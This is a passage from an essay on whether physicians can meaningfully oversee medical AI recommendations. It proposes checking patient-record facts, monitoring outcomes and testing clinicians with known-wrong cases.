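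Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and a physician can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. If she approves everything, 10 patients get a wrong decision, the same as without her. If she overrules 10 at random, on average 9 of them will have been right, so she replaces 9 right decisions to correct at most 1 wrong one. She harms more patients if she is conscientious and overrules the AI more often. Giving her more time or legal protection won't help unless it also helps her recognise errors.

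A physician who can't fault an AI's reasoning about a rare disease may still be able to check the facts in the record by asking the patient. The record may list a penicillin allergy that the patient never had, or give a weight in kilograms that is really in pounds. A better AI could notice some contradictions, but it couldn't detect a plausible false entry by reasoning alone. Language models also often repeat false details they are given. A reader's comment on Prasad's essay cites a 2025 experiment in *Communications Medicine* in which models repeated or elaborated on a planted false detail in 50 to 82 per cent of their outputs. Checking the facts is a much more realistic job for a clinician than redoing the AI's diagnosis, and a nurse could do much of it.

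Other kinds of oversight don't depend on spotting individual errors either. A hospital could compare the AI's decisions with patients' later diagnoses and stop using the AI if its error rate rose. This would come too late for the first patients harmed, but it could reveal mistakes that look convincing when each case is reviewed alone.

A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the AI's errors should measure whether they can. It could include recorded cases with known wrong recommendations in training sessions, then count how many of those recommendations the clinicians catch and how many correct ones they reject. If they caught 2 of 40 errors, the hospital shouldn't treat their approval as a safeguard, even if the law did. Article 14 calls for effective oversight but doesn't set a minimum number of errors that a clinician must catch.
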